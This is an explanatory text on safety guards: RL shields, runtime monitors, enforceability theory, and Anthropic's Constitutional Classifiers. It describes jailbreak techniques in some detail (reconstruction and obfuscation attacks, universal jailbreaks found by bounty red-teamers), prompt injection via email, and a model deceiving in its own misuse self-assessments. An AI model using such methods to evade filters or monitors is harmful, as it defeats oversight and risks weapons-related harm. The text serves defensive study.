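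### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far block an action if there is any chance that it leads to a violation. On a road or in a game with unpredictable opponents, this can rule out nearly every action. A probabilistic shield instead uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes one for Pac-Man, where the danger is being caught by a ghost.

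For each action a, the program calculates the lowest probability of a violation within the next k steps, assuming that the controller makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield allows a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 1% risk, the limit is 2%, and if it carries 20%, the limit is 40%. This relative test always leaves at least one action available, while a fixed limit of, say, 5% could leave none. When some action carries no risk at all, the test allows only risk-free actions, whatever the value of δ.

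Researchers have used the method on fairly complicated games. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, report that another group wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games, and that Atari agents using the resulting shields were the safest available at the time.

However, the relative test does not limit the total risk. Suppose the shield calculates risk over only the next step, and the safest action always has a 0.5% chance of causing a violation. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to a 1% chance. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one violation is 39% if the controller always takes the safest action, but 63% if it always takes an action with a 1% chance.

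Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in general, a shield can't both enforce a limit on the total risk and interfere as little as possible. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends a robot left or right. On each side, the robot can take a safe action or one that certainly wrecks it, and the rule allows at most a 50% chance of a wreck. A controller that takes the bad action on only one side stays within the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always wrecks the robot. If the coin lands left and the controller proposes the bad action, the shield can't tell what the controller would have done on the right. If the shield allows the action on both sides, a controller can exceed the limit. If it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a controller that takes the action only on that side and is therefore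 within the limit.

The original kind of shield avoids this problem because it allows no risk, so what happens on the other side doesn't matter. For cases where some risk is allowed, Heck and colleagues build shields that approve risky choices one at a time, and only when the total risk stays within the limit even if the controller takes every risk approved so far. In the coin example, such a shield would approve the bad action on one side and refuse it on the other. It can learn new choices only between runs. If it learned during a run, it would approve the bad action on whichever side the coin landed.

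The shields were tested on small simulated tasks. In one, a delivery drone had been trained to maximise its reward with no regard for safety, and the limit on total risk was 20%.

| Shield on the drone | Total risk of a violation | Share of proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | All |
| Original kind, no avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold relative to the safest action | 24% | All |
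| New kind, built up between runs | 16% | 54% |
| New kind, built from earlier records | 20% | 66% |

In this test, the shield with a relative threshold used the difference between two risks instead of their ratio, and it never intervened. The new shields gave the drone much more freedom than the original kind while staying within the limit. They need many examples, typically about 40,000 construction steps, and they rely on the model's probabilities being right.

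*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes that last assumption. It estimates each probability from samples as a range and guards against the worst values in the ranges. The shield is then safe with high confidence, and it becomes less restrictive as more samples narrow the ranges. The paper also proves that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This result is consistent with Heck and colleagues' theorem only if the two define a shield differently. The shield in Heck and colleagues' theorem has to evaluate each choice from the history of a single run.

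### Computing only what comes next

The water tank has 602 states, but the number of states grows very quickly when several things move at once. Five robots in a warehouse with 100 positions can be arranged in 10 billion ways, and a precomputed shield needs an answer for every action in each arrangement. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, point out that even looking up answers in a table that large can cause significant delays.

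An online shield does its calculations while the system runs, and only for situations that are about to arise. For example, a service robot entering a corridor has no route to choose until it reaches the far end. While it travels, the program calculates where the other robots could be by then, and how likely each of the robot's possible next routes is to cause a collision within a set number of steps. If another robot commits to a route during that time, the program can update the result. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that are too risky compared with the safest.

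This makes large and changing environments manageable, but it weakens the guarantee. The calculation has no maximum running time, so the robot must be able to wait if it arrives before the calculation finishes. The program also looks only a limited distance ahead, so it may let the robot into a position where every later choice is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the longest stretch between two decisions.

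### Rules that change during use

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building finds new obstacles, and each one adds to the rule. Corsi and colleagues divide the area around the robot into cells, 400 of them in their coarsest version. They compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant ones when the robot sees which cells contain obstacles. Computing a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games.

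To combine two shields, a program keeps the actions that both allow, then removes any dead ends. For example, when the small water tank is at 8 litres and there is still a second to wait, the shield for the level allows only closing the valve, while the shield for the three-second rule allows only leaving it open. No action is allowed by both, so the program deletes that state and repeats the rounds of removal from there. This is quicker than starting again because each shield has already discarded many actions.

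In simulation, preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The robot's control step was only a tenth of a second, though, so a real robot would often have to slow down or pause. The shield treats everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle, and the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one offers a safe action. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action if the obstacles don't move. The proof doesn't guarantee progress, and the robot sometimes got stuck in the simulations.

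The model can also change during use. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a proof in which some quantities are known only to lie within bounds, and tightens those bounds as observations come in, while the safety rule stays fixed.

### Making sure that something happens

A shield that only prevents bad events can't make a stuck robot move. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends shields to rules such as "keep returning to the charging station", which no finite record can show to be broken. Its shield works on controllers that choose actions at random, and it adjusts the probability of each action. Unsafe actions get a probability of zero. Actions that the robot must eventually stop taking become less likely each time it takes them. Actions that lead towards the goal become more likely each time the robot passes them over.

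Suppose that at a junction the controller turns towards the charger with probability 0.1 and away from it with probability 0.9, and that the shield adds 0.5 to the first number each time the robot turns away. After four misses the numbers are 2.1 and 0.9, so the chance of turning towards the charger is 70%. Once the chance of turning away falls to a chosen minimum, the shield blocks that turn. With a minimum of 5%, this happens after 34 misses. The count restarts when the robot turns towards the charger.

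An operator can change the size of these steps while the robot is working, for instance to make it return sooner when its battery is low. The shield can also take on new goals or cope with a failed actuator without retraining the controller. In tests on 383 random grids, the robot reached its goal region far more often with the shield than when the controller was just made more random, for a similar average reward. Stronger enforcement led to more visits but less reward, especially when the goal was far from where the robot earned its rewards. In a simulated moon landing, the original controller landed the craft safely but not necessarily on the pad, and the shield guided it to the pad.

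The rule "eventually recharge" sets no deadline, so a robot could satisfy it and still run out of power on the way to the charger. If the battery lasts 100 steps, the rule can instead be "recharge at least once every 100 steps", which is a safety property that an ordinary shield can enforce. The automaton then has to count the steps since the last charge, which can make the game up to 100 times larger.

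## How does a learned output filter decide what to block?

A learned output filter uses past examples to estimate whether a chatbot's text would help someone do harm, whereas the water tank's shield could check an exact number, the level in litres. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers make this estimate for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues described the original version in January 2025, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

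Both versions aim mainly at universal jailbreaks, reusable methods of getting past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained attacker can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong. That attacker needs a method that works nearly every time, so a filter can be useful even if it lets some answers through.

### From a list of rules to a score

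The constitution, a list of plain-language rules, permits mustard recipes, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. The developers turn the list into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover the categories on the list, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
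3. The developers add harmless questions from contractors, so that the classifier also learns what ordinary requests look like.
4. They train a language model on all of this to produce a score.

Without the permitted half of the list, the classifier refuses too much. When a new threat appears, the developers can add a category and generate more examples. But the finished classifier doesn't use the list itself, so if the examples represent a rule badly, the classifier will apply it badly, however clearly the rule was worded.

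The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's message. The other read the model's answer as it appeared and, after every token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. A stopped answer could not be restarted, so blocking depended on the highest estimate so far, and the developers gradually shifted the training towards that running maximum.

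To choose the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false blocks. On one collection of real chatbot conversations, for instance, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate in multi-turn exchanges by at most half a percentage point. The researchers then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

### Tests of the 2025 version

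In the main automated test, Sharma and colleagues sent 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, but this increase was too small to be statistically significant. It was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The system used 23.7% more computing power than the model alone.

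Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier prototype, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to use. The low refusal rate was measured on a later system, not the one these participants attacked.

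A public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test. For a week, anyone could try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

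The classifier is only one part of the guard. Sharma and colleagues traced one reported, apparently universal jailbreak of the prototype to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. A classifier's flags are also useless if nothing acts on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

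### Reading the answer beside the question

Further testing revealed two ways to get past the pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. No single piece looks suspicious to the input classifier. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, perhaps by calling the chemicals "food flavourings", so that the text reaching the output classifier resembles a recipe.

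These tricks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It checks the user's message first and then rechecks the whole exchange as the answer grows. The term "food flavouring" disguises an answer much less well when the classifier also reads the instruction to use it. The classifier that already read the input worked well on whole exchanges, so they didn't need to train a new one.

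In red-teaming, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the older pair. It took 50% more compute to run because a larger model now processed every answer.

### Sending only the suspicious cases on

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes compute. A cascade screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because an alarm only triggers a second check that the user never notices.

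Suppose the better classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the screening classifier used about a third as much and passed about 10% of traffic to the better classifier. The cascade therefore used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. Newer models and better engineering reduced this further, and the final cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

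A cascade can still miss attacks that its screening classifier doesn't flag, because those exchanges never reach the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screening threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their red-teaming data, though the screening classifier could still miss an attack unlike those.

Screening accounted for more than three-quarters of the compute the cascade still used. To reduce that compute much further, the developers needed a screening method that used almost none.

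### What a linear probe computes

The language model has already done much of the work of reading the conversation. For each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and training sets the w's and b. The total, z, is called a logit, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −3 means about 5%.

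Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

A simple probe can react too strongly to a single odd word. The probe in the new system therefore averages its logits over several tokens (16 during training), so it gives a high score only if the signs of harm persist. If one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it each have a logit of −2, the average is −1.25, or a probability of about 22%.

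Training also has to deal with answers that begin harmlessly. Two exchanges might open with the same page of harmless chemistry, after which only one turns to weapons. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so that page is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe's output towards 50% throughout the page, although nothing on it is harmful.

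Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the averaged logit. Suppose an exchange has three positions with logits of −3, −2 and 4. The last gets 99.7% of the weight, so if the exchange is harmful, the probe is barely penalized for classifying its harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the penalty falls on the one position where the probe raised a false alarm, which suits a filter that ends an answer at its first alarm.

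The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. It did better than the cascade's screening classifier and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged harmless science questions more often.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. The two were less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers were, perhaps because the probe uses the model's internal activations instead of reading the text afresh. The researchers chose the best mix using the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a simple average did nearly as well.

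### Combining the scores

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2, or a probability of about 88%. If the classifier gives −3, the combined logit is −0.25, or about 44%. If the classifier gives 1, the combined logit is 1.55, or about 82%. With a blocking threshold of 50%, the answer would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

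Only about 5.5% of traffic went to the classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute is about 0.055 in the units used earlier, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious failures found in red-teaming | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
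| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. If that pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the new system would add less than 1%.

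Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The improvement is smaller against their own version of the older classifier pair, which refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, which improved mainly by using less compute.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious failure if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. "No universal jailbreak" means no attack did this for all eight. The one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, therefore got answers to six or seven, which someone trying to build a weapon might consider a success.

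One failure is also too few to show that the final system is more robust than the older pair. At the older pair's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed. The researchers replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards before they tested the first cascade, and the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 while the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bounty hunters weren't the strongest possible attackers either. They found no universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

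### Where to put the threshold

In the example with 10,000 proposals, 1% broke the rule and just over half of the guard's blocks were mistakes. The share of mistaken blocks grows as violations become rarer. Suppose that 20 in a million exchanges are harmful, and that a filter blocks 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones. It blocks 19 of the 20 harmful exchanges and about 500 of the 999,980 harmless ones, so less than 4% of its blocks are correct.

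Raising the threshold lets more harm through, and how much more depends on how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges are. The next table, which is also illustrative, assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with centres far enough apart to give the rates above.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges stopped (of 20) | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
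|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.8 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| As in the example | 19 | 500 | 3.7% |
| Higher | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| Highest | 14 | 5 | 74% |

Raising the threshold from the low setting to the one in the example spares 4,500 harmless exchanges and lets through, on average, less than one more harmful exchange. Raising it from the higher setting to the highest spares only 45 and lets through three more. Interrupting 500 conversations in a million seems justified if one missed answer could contribute to an epidemic, but not if the filter is meant to catch swearing.

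A better classifier moves the curves further apart, which improves every row. An attacker tries to bring them closer together by disguising harmful outputs. In this example, a disguise that lowered the harmful scores by one standard deviation would cut detection from 95% to 74% at the same threshold. The developer might not notice, because the false-block rate would stay the same.

False blocks also add up across filters. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect particular kinds of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. Ten filters that each block 0.05% of harmless exchanges could together block up to 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million.

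### When the model rates its own conversation

A method that only alerts human reviewers can tolerate more false alarms than one that interrupts users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that only alerts reviewers, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason for the assessment.

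Self-assessment happens after the answer has reached the user, so it can detect misuse but not block it, and is not a guard in the sense used here. On the model Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the earlier example, that rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million exchanges. This would interrupt a lot of conversations if each one blocked an answer, but reviewers can start with the highest priority scores.

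Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory. A Chinese news report on the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), puts the increase at less than 2%. According to the report, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate, and reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for matching the stronger model's judgements. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. When the developers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases, so it seems to draw on a general understanding of harm.

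According to 凤凰网, when the developers tried using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, it cut the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learned from each block what to change before the next attempt. They get no such feedback when self-assessment runs in the background. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to Anthropic's safety staff. In one case, this uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer.

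The 78% figure measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both miss doesn't lower it. The model learned its judgements from a stronger model and may miss the same kinds of misuse. Self-assessment is also a weak check on the model itself, since a model that deceived people in its answers could do the same in its assessments.

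## Which rules can each kind of guard enforce?

A guard has to decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect, without knowing what will happen next. There are therefore some rules that no guard can enforce, whether it was trained on examples or derived from a formula. A guard must also recognise violations, and this is where learned classifiers and formally specified guards differ most.

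### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows only what the program has done so far. It can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will correct it, because the program might stop first. If a run breaks the rule, the monitor must be able to detect this after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

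One of his example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to keep track of whether the program has read a file. Another rule forbids a seller whose customer has paid from doing anything except delivering. The monitor can halt a seller who does something else, but a seller who stops without delivering hasn't broken the rule, so the customer may get nothing.

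Even some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the program. A guard can detect a violation of "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", but it can't prevent one by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Similarly, Auto GCAS needs a recovery manoeuvre because withholding the pilot's commands would not end an aircraft's dive.

Secrecy rules fail for a different reason, because a single run doesn't show whether a program leaks its secret. When the secret number is 7, a program that prints the secret produces the same output as one that always prints 7, though only the first reveals anything. So a monitor that sees one run can't enforce "reveal nothing about the secret" exactly. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading.

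All of this applies to learned classifiers too, because it depends on what a guard can observe and do when it decides. Even a classifier that interpreted every message correctly couldn't reliably predict whether a confirmation will arrive tomorrow.

### Holding an action back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold an action back and carry it out later, or insert actions of its own. To enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", the monitor signals to the program that the payment has gone through, but holds it until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the program never issues the confirmation, the payment is not made.

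The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a rule exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points, such as after each confirmation. The method fails if each payment needs its own confirmation and the payments overlap, as in payment 1, payment 2, confirmation 1, payment 3, confirmation 2, and so on. Every payment gets its confirmation, but one is always outstanding, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release what it holds. Ligatti and colleagues give the equivalent example of a program that opens and closes several resources.

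It must also be possible to delay the action. A monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. Payments often have the same problem. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the assistant can't write the confirmation until the payment has gone out.

Ray proves that a guard on irreversible actions can't enforce the payment rule at all. When the assistant proposes a payment, the guard can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the assistant has broken the rule and the guard can't reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant that was going to confirm. Substituting another action or deciding at random doesn't help.

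A designer can enforce a related safety property instead, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". That limits the problem to one unconfirmed payment, but the others have to wait.

### Caps, revoked access and personal information

Ray gives an exact test for guards of this sort. Suppose the guard can correctly check every fact that the rule mentions. Then it can stop every violation without interfering with an acceptable run if and only if the rule is a safety property and the guard has enough memory to recognise when a sequence of actions breaks it. The table applies the test to the assistant that sends email and moves money.

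| Rule | What the guard needs | Exactly enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never exceed a daily cap on transfers to one recipient | A running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock | Yes |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | A record of whether the user has revoked it | Yes |
| Never email personal information to anyone off the approved list | The list, and a correct judgement of what the message contains | Only with a judge that never errs |
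| Confirm every payment eventually | Knowledge of the future | No |

If the daily cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Bob $450 today, the guard allows another $50 but blocks another $100. The guard needs a trustworthy clock because an assistant that supplied its own dates could label today's payment as tomorrow's.

Unlike the water tank's shield, this guard doesn't need to look ahead, because in Ray's model blocking an action has no outside effect and so can never break a safety property. That assumption is reasonable for most emails and payments. But if a task moves money through an intermediate account, blocking the second transfer leaves the money there. The designer would then have to treat the two transfers as one action or make the guard look ahead.

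Real judges make mistakes. Ray had 23 language models rate 132 short instructions from a benchmark for software agents. A harmful instruction got a higher score than an acceptable one 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The judges saw the instructions without context, which probably made the task harder.

### When nobody can tell whether a rule can be broken

Before installing a rule, a designer wants to know whether any sequence of actions could break it. If none could, the guard would never step in, and the rule probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule language.

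A checker cannot always determine whether an agent could ever break a rule if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is at zero. Two such counters and a list of instructions are enough to imitate any computer program, so a rule could carry out one step of a program each time the agent acts and count as broken when the program finishes. To check this rule, the checker would have to determine whether the program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no general method can solve.

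A guard could still enforce the rule, since it only has to run the next step and see whether the program has finished. But checking every such rule in advance becomes impossible.

Spending caps avoid the problem because their totals only rise, and the rule compares them only with fixed numbers. Each day gets a new counter, so no total needs resetting. With a $500 cap and whole-dollar payments, the checker has to distinguish only 502 cases. These are the 501 totals from $0 to $500 and a single case for anything higher, since a total that has passed the cap never comes back down. The checker also has to examine only one recipient, because payments to one don't affect another's total.

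Comparing one total with another can bring the problem back, because the difference between two rising totals can fall as well as rise. For example, "Never refund more than the customer has paid" compares total refunds with total payments. One such rule may be easy to check, but designers have to restrict how rules combine these comparisons if they want a checker that always gives an answer.

### Writing rules for software agents

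*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider.

The rules were tested on three agents. With them, a simulated household robot carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. A driving system obeyed the traffic rules in every scenario tested. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules stopped over 90% of the risky programs.

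The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the hazards, so the results show that the language can express the rules, but not that a designer would have thought of them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot's hazards, and kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios. The guard enforces a model's rules as exactly as a person's, so the remaining failures come from what o1's rules left out.

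A condition can also look more exact than it is. One of Wang and colleagues' examples, "contains_sensitive_info", is named like ordinary code but requires a judgement about meaning. Another detects destructive commands such as "rm", which deletes files, but a program can delete a file in other ways. Schneider warned in 2000 that his ban on sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, some of which may be deep inside the system.

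Conditions of this kind can also be too broad. According to the paper, the rules flagged 333 of the code agent's programs, and the researchers found 58 of them harmless on inspection. These false alarms were all in four of the 25 risk categories, and they made up every flag in those four. One rule, for instance, checked only for a way of loading stored data that can run hidden code, so it flagged 24 programs whose data was harmless.

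Some rules depend on where an instruction came from. An assistant should forward a file when its user asks, but not when a stranger's email tells it to (an attack known as prompt injection). The proposed action can be identical in both cases, so a judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance. Ray built 123 such pairs and gave the judges the context too. A model with three billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier 56% of the time (counting ties as half), and one with seven billion did so 97% of the time.

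CaMeL, a design for software agents, lets code check the origin instead. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one language model receives the user's request and writes a plan, while a second reads untrusted material but can't use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the plan as a Python program and reports that CaMeL resisted prompt injection much better than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

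Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the latest email and send the summary to Alice. If the email contains an order to send bank statements to a stranger, the second model may repeat the order in its summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. The model could still write a false summary, because the checks cover where data comes from and where it goes, not whether it is true.

### How many requirements can code enforce?

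Hong and colleagues surveyed 80 benchmarks for agents' security or safety. Of these, 49 stated no requirements and 19 gave only broad goals (together 85%), such as refusing "anything unsafe" without explaining the term. Seven stated requirements precise enough to check, and the other five were unclear.

Almost all the precise rules were for agents with a narrow job. An airline assistant has a short list of tools, so someone can write down what each one must never do. That is much harder for an agent that can use a whole computer.

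The researchers then examined the rules for an airline assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They counted a requirement as enforceable if ordinary code could guarantee it.

| Assistant | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple methods were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements (95%). Usually the code compares a few values before a tool call, for instance to stop the airline agent from cancelling a flight the customer has already taken. Other simple methods are a fixed confirmation step and a pre-written message. The other five requirements, all medical, needed code that tracks the order of events or the flow of information.

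Four kinds of requirement were beyond the reach of code:

- **Tone and role.** A medical assistant should stay neutral and not offer its own medical judgement.
- **No invented information.** The airline agent may state only what the user or its tools have provided.
- **Following a procedure.** The agent should collect the customer's details before asking about the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but people ask in many ways.

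A different design can make some of these rules enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking agent into stages, so that the stage that asks about the trip can't start until another stage has the customer's details. Detecting invented information still requires a judge that can compare an answer with its sources.

In the last part of the study, they ran the agents with and without the coded checks.

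| Test | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without the checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

Violations fell to zero in every test with the checks, but the study's method guaranteed this, because it counted a violation whenever a check would have fired, and guarded agents couldn't carry out an action that made a check fire. The results on task success are more informative, since critics often say that guards interfere with agents' work. Success rose in all four tests, though the airline gains could be chance because there were only 50 airline tasks. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent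 that learns why its action failed can try something else.

The 74% is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound, because someone might find ways to enforce more of the requirements. But it describes only three sets of rules, and a company's own rules might be quite different. The medical rules are also partly artificial. The researchers couldn't find a suitable set, so they used language models to generate one, in part by listing possible hazards. Including the medical rules didn't inflate the result, since the other two assistants alone would give 86%. However, code can enforce ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements only after an expert has written down facts such as the right dosage units for each drug. The researchers lacked that knowledge and left those ten out of the tests.

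### Why "no help with a biological weapon" is harder

"Never give anyone meaningful help with a biological weapon" has the form of a safety property, because a particular answer would break it, but "meaningful help" is hard to define. The same page about growing bacteria can help a student, a vaccine researcher or an attacker. How much it helps the attacker depends on what they already know and have obtained elsewhere. A list of forbidden words would block textbooks and miss harmful answers that use other words.

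A learned filter has the advantage of needing only examples that people can label, not a definition, but the labels have to make sense. Hong and colleagues came across a benchmark in which an agent should refuse, for privacy reasons, to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", but should answer an almost identical question that begins "after assessing recent discussions". No sensible rule fits both, and a classifier trained on such pairs would learn the wording rather than the principle.

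Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that some rules are hard to enforce however well they are drafted. Language models can write programs, and a filter might have to block the harmful ones. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide from a program's text whether the program behaves in a given way. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. But virus detection shows that the task is still hard in practice.

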